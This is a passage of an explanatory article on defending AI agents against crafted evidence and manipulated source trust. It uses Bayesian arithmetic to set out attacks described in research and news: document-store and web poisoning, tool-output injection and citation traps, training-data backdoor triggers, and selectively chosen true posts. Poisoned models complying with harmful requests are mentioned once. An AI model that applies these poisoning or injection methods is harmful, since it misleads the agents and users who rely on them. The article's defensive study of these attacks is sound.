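# Protecting an AI agent's beliefs from crafted evidence and manipulated source trust

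## Beliefs, evidence and source trust in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before it picks the next one. An agent might search the web, read its owner's email, query a database or send a payment. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes a loop in which the agent forms a picture of the world from its inputs, uses it to plan, acts within the limits set by the host system, and receives the result as new input.

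Much of an AI agent's input comes from people its owner has never met. These people write the web pages, supplier documents and support tickets the agent reads, and run the other agents that answer its questions. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to change what the agent believes, and so what it does, without touching its software. Defending against this draws on computer security to determine who can write to each source, and on probability theory to determine how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

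### What a belief is, and where it sits

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, treat "belief" as an engineering abstraction and state that they do not claim language models hold beliefs as people do. In this sense, a belief is a claim the agent treats as true to some degree and acts on, and the word implies nothing about inner experience. For example, a purchasing agent that pays invoices into a certain account, and would stop if it learned the account had closed, has a belief about that account, whether or not anyone can find a stored sentence that states it.

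The "degree" is the agent's confidence, or the probability it gives the claim. A few systems store this as a number. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of each attribute. For example, the entry for a person's employer might be 0.87 for one company, 0.08 for another and 0.05 for unknown. Most agents keep no such record, so an assessor has to get the number by questioning them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked a model the same multiple-choice question between 200 and 500 times and counted the answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, compared the scores a model gave to YES and NO as its next word. Only the first method lets the model reason before answering, so the two can give different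 figures for the same belief.

An agent's beliefs can be stored in four places. The oldest are in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this parametric memory. The model uses it without looking anything up, and nobody can read it as a list of claims. Other beliefs are in the current input, or context window, which holds everything the model reads at a given step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the documents and tool results so far. The context window lasts as long as the session.

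The third place is a retrieval store. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes the original version, which indexed passages of Wikipedia as lists of numbers and returned those closest to the question. This closeness measures similarity of topic, so a false passage about the right subject scores as well as a true one.

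The fourth is persistent memory, the notes or records that an agent keeps and reads again in later sessions. It often uses the same retrieval machinery, with the agent's own history in place of Wikipedia, but someone has to decide what to store, when to revise it, how to resolve conflicts between entries and what to delete. In many systems the agent makes those decisions itself. It can read a claim on a web page, save a summary to memory, and a month later read the summary as something it already knew. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record the origin of their evidence, describes saving such a claim to memory as turning an attack on one run into a long-term failure of provenance, the record of where information came from and the channels it passed through.

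### Commands and claims

An outsider who controls a page that an AI agent reads can try to manipulate the agent with instructions or with claims. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions in external content meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that claims alone are enough to manipulate an agent. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* gives the example of an agent choosing a supplier from search results that repeatedly call one firm the gold standard and raise doubts about its competitors. The agent does the task its owner gave it, but bases its recommendation on material that someone else arranged.

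A common defence against prompt injection is a filter that classifies incoming text as malicious or ordinary before it reaches the agent. A filter built to find commands can look for signs such as an order addressed to an assistant, wording hidden from human readers, or a request to send data somewhere. The supplier reviews have none of these features. Every sentence in them could appear in an honest review, and the text alone doesn't reveal that they are false or that one party wrote them all. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with well-developed injections, writing that catching them becomes as hard as catching a lie, often without the necessary context.

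In practice, attackers mix the two kinds of attack. In 2025, outside researchers reported a prompt injection to OpenAI that was disguised as a routine email about staff records. The email told the assistant to pass on an employee's details and falsely claimed that the assistant was authorized to do so. The attack worked half the time in testing. The assistant would have had less reason to follow the command if it had not accepted the claim.

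*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how far claims alone can mislead agents. In its benchmark, five agents built on models from 2024 judged whether claims were true with the help of ten retrieved passages, some of which were poisoned, meaning that the testers had planted misleading material for the agents to retrieve. With no poison, 7.9% of the verdicts were wrong. The figure rose to 40.2% with one poisoned passage and 55.8% with three, and five added little more. (These rates leave out cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.) Flat, news-agency prose misled the agents in 54.8% of verdicts, against 42.4% for formal prose thick with citations and 36.9% for rumour, which is a problem for any defence that filters by tone. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the mechanism does not depend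 on the model's age, because the passages served as evidence and the agents had no independent way to check them.

### How far a report should move a belief

To say that an agent has moved too far, one needs a standard for how far it should have moved. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. A confidence *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1−*p*), so 0.90 is 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. When new evidence arrives, the rule is

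$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} \;=\; \ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \;+\; \ln\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

The fraction in the last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the items of evidence are independent, their terms add up to a running sum. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses this form to track whether a model's reasoning is still on course.

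Suppose the evidence is a source's report on a claim that is either true or false. Source trust, *r*, is the weight the agent gives to what the source says. In this simple case, it is the probability that the source reports correctly, whether the claim is true or false. The source therefore affirms a true claim with probability *r* and a false one with probability 1−*r*. A report in favour multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *r*/(1−*r*), and a report against divides them by the same amount. If *r* is 0.5, the report doesn't change the odds. If *r* is below 0.5, a report in favour should lower the odds and a report against should raise them. The same ratio appears in voting theory. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) explains that the Nitzan–Paroush rule weights each voter by the logarithm of *r*/(1−*r*).

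Suppose an agent has confidence 0.90 in a claim and receives contrary reports from sources it trusts at 0.8, so that each report divides the odds by 4. The first report lowers the odds from 9 to 2.25 and the confidence to 0.69. The second lowers the odds to 0.56 and the confidence to 0.36, and the third lowers the confidence to 0.12. After three reports from moderately good sources, the agent thinks a claim it was confident in is probably false, and it is right to do so if the reports are what they seem to be.

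| Independent contrary reports | Confidence, *r* = 0.6 | Confidence, *r* = 0.8 | Confidence, *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Kawada and Kellis (2026) show in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that when a question has more than two possible answers, a single number for trust is enough only if the source spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. If a source tends to give one particular answer when it is wrong, a report of that answer is weaker evidence than the source's overall accuracy would suggest.

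The more dangerous assumption is independence. Multiplying by 4 three times is correct only if, given the truth, each report would have come out the same regardless of the others. If the second and third reports just repeat the first, the probability should stay at 0.69. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that an exact update has to judge each new item in light of everything that came before it, and few systems can guarantee that. Huang and colleagues tested the simplest failure on a synthetic benchmark. They showed two small fine-tuned models a chain of eight reports that only relayed an earlier observation, and the prompt stated that the reports were copies. Under Bayes' rule the log-odds should not have changed, but they moved by about 1.0 in one model and 1.1 in the other, roughly the distance between probabilities of 0.90 and 0.77. Extra training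 on matched examples cut the drift by about nine tenths, though the models were still told which reports were copies, and a deployed agent usually has to find that out.

Separate observations can also be dependent if they share a source. Suppose a source has been right three times and never wrong, which gives it an expected reliability of 0.8 under Huang and colleagues' formula. Three new contrary observations from that source should together divide the odds of a belief by 20, whereas three unrelated sources with the same record would divide them by 64. The single source has less effect because the agent is unsure how reliable it is, and that doubt applies to all three reports. A confidence of 0.9 would fall to 0.31 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

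Real models do not follow this arithmetic, but it provides a standard for comparison. Guo and colleagues told small open models that a hint came from a predictor whose accuracy on four-way questions was 25%, which is chance, or zero. The hint pulled the models towards the hinted answer in both cases, although it should have had no effect in the first and a negative one in the second. Kawada and Kellis found that on arithmetic problems all nine models they measured gave their own prior answer only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight Bayes' rule assigns. If the prior in the worked example is given a weight of 0.4, a single contrary report from the 0.8 source leaves confidence at about 0.38 instead of 0.69. The effect of an attacker's three reports will also vary between agents, because models differ considerably in how they respond to evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific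 Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of scientific evidence multiplied the odds on the true outcome by about 2.7 for Qwen3 and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.

### What an outsider can work on

An attacker can manipulate three quantities in the formula: the evidence, the trust the agent gives its source, and the number of reports that look independent. In the example, an attacker who wants the agent's confidence below one half could forge two reports from sources at 0.8. They could also raise one source's trust from 0.8 to 0.95, after which a single report is enough. Or they could make one report and have a second account repeat it, which takes almost no effort if the agent counts each account as a separate source. Li and colleagues call the resulting agreement manufactured consensus. Small changes in trust matter especially near the top of its range. Raising trust from 0.95 to 0.99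 looks like a small correction, but it makes every report from that source count about five times as much.

An outsider's access determines which of these they can attempt. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes four kinds of control over a generative AI system, which correspond fairly well to the places where beliefs are held.

| Access | What the outsider can do | Where it acts first |
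|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter samples the model will learn from | Weights |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service | Weights |
| Query access | Submit inputs to the running system | Current input |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages the system will read while running | Retrieval store, or current input by way of a tool |

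Persistent memory has no separate row because an outsider seldom needs to write to it directly. The agent writes to it after reading something the outsider could reach, and Singh lists a published memory attack that needed only query access. NIST also classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box (everything, including the weights) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing). Evidence attacks usually involve resource control with little inside knowledge. For example, the attacker studied by Zhan and colleagues could alter what tools returned but could not see the agent's internal state, standing instructions or weights. Zhan and colleagues judge such access easiest to get where agents choose third-party tools by their descriptions or where a retrieval store accepts user contributions, harder where the attacker must push a page up the search rankings, and hardest where the agent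 uses only a closed set of interfaces.

Trusting outside sources less makes an agent less likely to believe crafted evidence but more likely to reject a true correction. Suppose the agent's belief, held at 0.90 confidence, is out of date, and its owner has set trust in every outside source to 0.55 for safety. Each honest report against the belief then divides its odds by about 1.2, so it takes eleven independent reports to bring confidence below one half. With trust set to 0.8, it takes two. Zhan and colleagues describe the converse problem, that deferring to outside sources makes an agent invent fewer facts but also makes it easier to deceive.

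Their benchmark also found that agents sometimes rejected true claims because of the wording. When a true claim was phrased with scientific caution ("results suggest" instead of "results prove"), agents got it wrong 14.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the confident version. Cautious wording made almost no difference for false claims, with error rates of 43.1% and 45.7%. An attacker might therefore be able to get a correction ignored by restating it more cautiously, without contradicting it.

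## Finding where fabricated evidence can enter

To find out how false material could reach an agent, a defender can list everything the agent reads and who can change each item. Most such lists include a document store, the open web, the tools the agent calls, and the data the developer used to train the model. People without a login can sometimes add to a source. For example, if a company's support agent searches past customer tickets as well as the company's manuals, any customer can add text to its document store by filing a ticket.

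### Document stores

An outsider who adds only a handful of texts to a document store can often make a model answer a chosen question wrongly, even if the store holds millions of texts. In the attack described in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the outsider picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts that the retriever will return for that question and that will lead the model to give the wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in benchmark tests. The store's size offers little protection because the model sees only the few passages that the retriever ranks highest, so the added texts only have to outrank others for that one question.

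The two conditions give a defender two separate quantities to measure. For a given question,

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \;=\; P(\text{planted text retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

and either factor can be small. A text stuffed with the words of the question may rank high and change nothing, while a convincing forgery on a neighbouring topic may never reach the model. The first factor is cheap to check. The defender takes the questions the agent has to get right, such as which account to pay, runs them through the retriever, and counts how many of the returned passages come from documents that an outsider could have written or edited. Predictable questions deserve the most attention, since an attacker has to guess the question before writing text to match it.

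*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG, the attack behind the 90% figure, works only when the retriever returns more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. If it returns five passages and each supports one answer or the other, the attacker needs at least three. A store with plenty of good material on a question is therefore harder to poison than one with a single stale page, and defences that compare the answers from different passages depend on this. But the same paper introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text per question and can also change the answers to related questions, so limiting each outsider to one or two uploads is not reliable protection.

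In their claim-checking benchmark, Zhan and colleagues put the poisoned passages straight into the search results, so the benchmark measures only the second factor. They later tested five newer agents on search results in which five of the ten passages were poisoned. On average, these agents gave wrong verdicts in 42.5% of the cases they decided, compared with 58.4% for the older agents under the same conditions. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was wrong in 26.3% of cases and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, in 52.4%. Newer models resist better, but forged passages that reach them still have a good chance of working.

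### What makes a fabrication convincing

That chance depends on the quality of the forgery. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, built a benchmark called MisBelief to measure how much editing helps. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty. The easy claims plainly contradict known facts, while the hard ones stay close to the article but change or omit something important. GPT-4.1 then wrote the supporting evidence in three roles. A planner wrote first drafts, then a reviewer flagged conflicts with well-known facts and a refiner rewrote the flagged drafts while keeping the false conclusion. The reviewer and refiner repeated these steps for several rounds. The finished benchmark has 4,800 claims with evidence, across eight subjects.

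The model under test read a claim with its evidence and rated its belief from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives average scores for the hard claims. The last column gives the scores with a defence that puts a warning before the evidence.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | One round | Three rounds | Three rounds, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
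| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 | 2.71 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 | not tested |

First drafts barely moved the scores, and they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. A single round of criticism and rewriting produced most of the change, and each later round added less. Testing an agent with hastily written false documents can therefore mislead, because the agent may reject all of them and still accept a version that somebody has edited once.

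Across all models and grades, belief in the false claims rose by an average of 93.0%, or about 1.6 points. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, and the easy claims show the largest percentage increases mainly because their scores started near the bottom. On the hard claims, the average score rose from 2.1 to 3.8, crossing the midpoint from disbelief to belief.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models more susceptible. This conclusion rests on one comparison, between Qwen-turbo with its reasoning step on and off, which they count as two of their seven models. After three rounds, the reasoning version's scores were 23.1% higher, although it had been slightly more sceptical before it saw any evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning fits a model's premises together and so makes a coherent forgery more convincing. That may be right, but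 one model is weak support for a general rule. There is even less support for their finding that the larger Qwen2.5 model believes more than the smaller one, because the larger model gave the false claims higher scores before it read any evidence, and its scores then rose less.

The shift in belief carried over into advice. Wan and colleagues gave models 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after showing them the evidence. GPT-5 changed its advice in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 37.6%. GPT-5 often replaced a cautious recommendation with a riskier one. One piece of third-round evidence was enough to raise GPT-5's belief scores by 85.4%, so an attacker doesn't need to flood the input.

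Some of this movement is reasonable, since human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated items credible. The mistake is to trust text of unknown origin as much as a known reporter would deserve. Checking each sentence does not fix this, because many are hard to disprove and an attacker can also mislead by selecting true ones.

The defence in the table's last column, Deceptive Intent Shielding, tries to avoid the problem of disproof. A second model reads each item and writes a note on what the item seems designed to make the reader believe and how, such as by selective citation. The model under test reads the note before the evidence. Belief scores fell by an average of 31.8% when GPT-4.1 wrote the notes and 11.0% when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries, which may have helped it to recognise them. GPT-5 is a stronger model, but its notes were less effective, lowering its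 own average belief score on the hard claims only from 3.91 to 3.37. Even with the best notes, every model was more convinced of the hard claims than it had been with no evidence.

A bigger problem is that every claim in the benchmark is false, so a warning that made the model doubt everything would score very well. Wan and colleagues support the method by showing that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated items as supporting the false claim, but honest evidence also supports the claim it is offered for. Before adopting such a warning, a defender should test it on genuine reports and count how many true claims it makes the agent reject.

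### Open web search

Anyone can publish a web page, so on the open web an attacker's main task is to get the page retrieved. In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how hard this is on deployed products. As he described in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he put an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the claim appeared in the Gemini app and in the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

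The test shows how easy the attack is on a subject that nobody else has written about. Gizmodo noted that people hardly ever search for the topic, so Germain's page had no competition for retrieval and no page contradicted it. When Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later published an article that ranked herself first, the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain attributes this to the several pages that by then mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, the chatbot treated the debunking as support. Networks of sites that repeat one another would exploit the same weakness.

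Companies were already using the method for profit. Germain found that a cannabis gummy brand had got an AI system to describe its products as free from side effects. Germain also found AI answers about hair transplant clinics and gold investments that drew on the promoters' own press releases. More pages compete on these subjects than in the hot dog example, but few may directly answer a narrow commercial question.

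Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misinformation. Those corrections dealt with one famous example and came too late for any agent that had already saved the claim to its memory. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google later added manipulation of AI answers to its spam policies, but told reporters this only clarified rules it already enforced.

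There is some sign of a broader change since then. Lily Ray, the search specialist who first alerted Germain to the problem, has measured how often Google's AI Overviews cite lists in which a company ranks itself first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these citations fell by 38% and that 83% of the answers citing such a list leave out the company that wrote it. So a citation does not always mean that the system has accepted the claim, and a defender monitoring an agent should record both which pages it cites and which of their claims it repeats.

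An attacker can also plant evidence without running a website. Deep-research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that, on many common topics, these agents keep returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages. Anyone who can comment on or edit one of those pages can therefore put text where the agents are likely to find it. In tests on subjects such as investment advice and antivirus software, as few as 13 words on a single page could be enough for the agents to retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, agents that retrieved the text cited it about two times in three.

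Zhang and colleagues could stop the attack by removing user-generated pages from the results, but this made the reports worse. Simple anomaly detectors did not reliably spot the planted text or its effects. Zhang and colleagues did not attack ChatGPT Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research because, as Search Engine Journal explains, poisoning the live web to reach them would have been unethical. They measured only what those tools cite. Gemini relied on user-generated content 12.1% of the time, and OpenAI's tool did so much less often. This indicates some exposure, but the attack's success rates may differ from those on the test systems.

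### Tool outputs

When an agent calls a tool, both the people who run the tool and the people who supply its data can influence what the agent reads. A company may choose its flight-booking service carefully and still have no control over who writes the hotel descriptions. Zhan and colleagues use the term Adversarial Environmental Injection for an attack in which someone who never addresses the agent alters what its tools return, so that the agent works from a false picture of its surroundings.

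Their test harness, Potemkin, sits between the agent and its tools. It intercepts the tools' responses and alters them before they reach the agent, without changing the agent's own code or instructions. It can connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. It uses saved copies of search results and papers instead of live services so that testers can repeat a run under the same conditions.

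The poisoned passages described above are one of Potemkin's two attacks. They change what the agent believes, an effect Zhan and colleagues call drift. The other attack changes where the agent goes, and it can work even if the agent believes nothing false. To test it, Zhan and colleagues took a citation network of 9,878 real papers and inserted fake ones whose references led in circles of two, three or five steps. An agent reviewing the literature on a subject follows references from paper to paper, so once it opens a fake, it may follow references to more fakes and end up back where it started.

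The five older agents entered a trap in 59.1% of runs, and in those runs about 55% of the papers they visited were fake. Fakes that claimed to come from leading venues caught agents in 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for fakes with obvious anomalies. One agent, built on Llama-3, entered traps in only 5.6% of runs, but this doesn't show resistance, because it used its tools as the task required in only 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 ended in the trap. Anyone who reports a low attack rate should first confirm that the agent was doing the task.

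Newer agents have improved less at avoiding traps than they have on poisoned passages. The five that Zhan and colleagues tested later, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, entered traps in 72.7% of runs on average. Zhan and colleagues call this essentially unchanged, which is true if we exclude the Llama-3 agent, because the other four older agents also averaged 72.7%.

A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in about a quarter of the poisoned cases but entered 58% of the traps, so an assessor has to run both tests. Zhan and colleagues make the stronger claim that resistance to one attack often goes with greater vulnerability to the other. Their results don't support this, because the two newer agents that drifted least, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also entered the fewest traps. The two failures can also occur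 together. Agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 listed the fake papers as key works in their reviews, so for them getting lost also led to false beliefs.

Two simple defences show how much general suspicion can reduce an agent's usefulness. One is a filter that discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other is an instruction to examine tool outputs critically. In an exploratory test, each cut the success rate of the citation traps from 48.5% to zero. Against poisoned passages, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 22%, and the instruction lowered it to 14%. But with no attack under way, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and 54% with the instruction. Few owners would accept an agent that fails at about half of its ordinary work. The citation traps can probably be stopped more easily and with less loss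 of performance, since an agent going in circles leaves a visible pattern in its log.

### Training data

An outsider can get text into a model's training data by publishing it on the public web, where developers collect much of that data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Developers also buy examples from contractors for fine-tuning (additional training that shapes a model's behaviour), and an attacker might infiltrate those contractors.

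Fabricated evidence can enter through a model's training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack that added false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Such a model needs no special input to state the false claim, and the agent's owner has no document to find and delete.

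Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally without it. This gave them a habit without changing what they took to be true about the world. Later experiments also taught habits, using triggers that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests.

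Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This was surprising because earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. It is also unclear how long a trigger lasts. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching trigger, and the researchers did not test whether triggers survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

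The 250-document result doesn't show how many documents it takes to plant a false belief. A trigger phrase can be a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it, whereas a false claim about a common drug has to compete with every accurate text on that drug. If competition matters in training as it does in retrieval, beliefs about obscure subjects should be the easiest to plant, but neither study tested this. An earlier experiment that Souly and colleagues cite comes closer to planting a belief. About 100 poisoned examples, added during fine-tuning, were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

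An agent's owner can seldom inspect the training data, let alone change it, but can switch off retrieval and tools, ask the model the questions that matter most, and compare its answers with a trusted reference. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* proposes an algorithm that automates this check by comparing a model's outputs with relationships recorded in a knowledge graph, a structured database of facts. Because the algorithm examines outputs, it can catch a false statement whether it came from the weights, a document or a tool, if the graph covers the subject.

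## Recognising misleading truths and false agreement

An outsider can mislead an agent using only true statements. Fact-checking each statement doesn't show who selected it, whether it is relevant to the question, or whether the sites that repeat it all copied it from one source.

### Choosing which true facts the agent sees

Suppose a purchasing agent must judge whether a supplier delivers 90% or 60% of its orders on time, and it sees records of five deliveries, all punctual. If the five are a random sample, the records are about 7.6 times as probable under the 90% rate as under the 60% rate, since (0.9/0.6)⁵ ≈ 7.6. If the supplier picked five punctual deliveries from a hundred past orders, the records should not change the agent's belief, because a firm with 60 punctual deliveries can supply five as easily as a firm with 90. The strength of the evidence depends on how the records were selected.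 The agent can't learn this by checking them against the delivery log, because they are genuine in both cases.

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of selection in an attack called Generative Montage, named after the film technique of suggesting a meaning through the order of shots. The attacker picks a rumour, and language models play three roles. A Writer drafts an account from true reports that makes the rumour plausible without asserting it. An Editor splits the draft into short posts and orders them so that a reader will infer the unstated connection. A Director stands in for the reader, rejecting anything the reports don't support and sending back drafts that aren't persuasive enough. Accounts the attacker controls then publish the posts as if they came from unrelated people.

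Hu and colleagues tested the attack in a simulation built from tweets about six real news events. The attack used tweets labelled true or non-rumour as source material, and its 1,090 target claims were rumours labelled false or unverified. The agent under attack read the posts, wrote down its conclusions, and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

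In the follow-up study by Hu, He and colleagues (2026), *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, eight proprietary models accepted the rumour in an average of 74.4% of runs, and six open-weight models in 70.3%. The rates ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model tested, so the averages may overstate how vulnerable current systems are. They also measure acceptance of unsupported claims, which may turn out to be true.

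The editing mattered a great deal. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded in 77.0% of runs, compared with 63.5% without the Director's feedback and 26.8% with a single prompt in place of the whole procedure. As with forged documents, testing only first drafts understates the risk. The number of posts mattered less, and in the one model tested with different numbers, success peaked at 11 to 15 posts and fell when there were more.

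Attackers can also select from what ordinary people have written. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe attacks on fake-news detectors in which the attacker inserts real user comments instead of writing new ones.

The errors survived review by other agents. In the follow-up study, five runs of the same model read the same posts, and a majority vote among them still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge, which saw the posts and all five reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. That judge was a small DeepSeek model that had itself accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an analyst, so its results are weak evidence of how a stronger reviewer would perform. The voting result is easier to generalise because all five analysts had the same evidence.

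### Changing how much one fact counts

Every argument relies on steps from evidence to conclusion, many of them unstated. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, attacked single steps like these. Their one-relation attack adds one sentence that casts doubt on whether the evidence is enough for the conclusion. The sentence is meant to be true according to the source the agent is already reading.

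In one test, the model GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged, with confidence 0.93, that a piece of code was vulnerable because it could let an attacker insert commands into a web page. After a note was added truthfully stating that a different operation stayed within its memory limits, Luna called the code safe, with confidence 0.98, although the flaw was still there. By Bayes' rule, the note should not have changed Luna's confidence. It followed from code that Luna had already read, so it was certain to be true whichever verdict was right, and its likelihood ratio was 1.

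Hu and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which each step of an argument adds to an answer's score. If the correct answer leads by γ and one step contributes *d* to that lead, weakening the step by a fraction *t* leaves a lead of

$$\gamma - d\,t$$

If the lead is 1 and a step contributes 3, weakening that step by more than a third reverses the decision. The risk is therefore greatest when a narrow lead depends on one large item of evidence.

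They tested 18 models on 1,000 questions about medical abstracts and 1,000 pieces of code, of which half were vulnerable, and counted only cases that a model had first answered correctly. When the attacker could try up to ten sentences, one at a time, and see the model's answer to each, the attack reversed 54.9% of decisions by proprietary models and 80.0% of those by open-weight models. An outsider who plants text once and never sees the result has a harder task. With one sentence chosen in advance, the attack reversed 36.6% of Luna's medical answers and 32.0% of its code verdicts, compared with 26.8% and 20.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Even in this single-sentence test, the attacker knew the correct answer and the evidence the model would read.

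The open-weight average is high largely because of the code task, where the attack reversed 93.1% of correct verdicts. But the open-weight models were right only 54.4% of the time before the attack, on a task where guessing scores 50%, so many of those correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses.

To test whether the choice of step and the wording mattered, Hu and colleagues compared the attack with two controls on 100 cases in each subject, with Luna as both attacker and target. The table gives the share of correct answers reversed.

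| Added sentence | Medical, average sentence | Medical, best of three | Code, average sentence | Code, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casts doubt on the key step | 35.7% | 55% | 20.0% | 37% |
| Casts doubt on a minor step | 15.3% | 27% | 11.0% | 21% |
| Neutrally restates the key evidence | 4.7% | 11% | 17.0% | 28% |

The effect is clear in the medical task, where doubt about the key step reversed five times as many answers as a neutral sentence did, with three tries per case. In the code task, the neutral sentence reversed nearly as many verdicts, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.136). Part of the effect there may come from drawing attention to one part of the code, or from verdicts that were unstable anyway.

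Most of these sentences would have passed a fact-check. As the checker, Luna found source support for 88% of the sentences that had succeeded against it in medicine and 96% in code. When it read the whole text to look for a sentence that didn't belong, it identified the planted one in fewer than 9% of cases and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the untouched abstracts. Luna also wrote the sentences, so a different checker might do better.

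Both attacks add evidence on whether reasoning makes models easier to mislead, which Wan and colleagues had tested on only one model. Generative Montage succeeded more often when two small models were asked to reason step by step, by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. In the medical task, the one-relation attack worked better on all five reasoning-trained models than on their ordinary counterparts, but in the code task it worked less well on two of the five. Reasoning clearly isn't a defence, but the evidence that it makes models easier to mislead is mixed.

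### Counting one report many times

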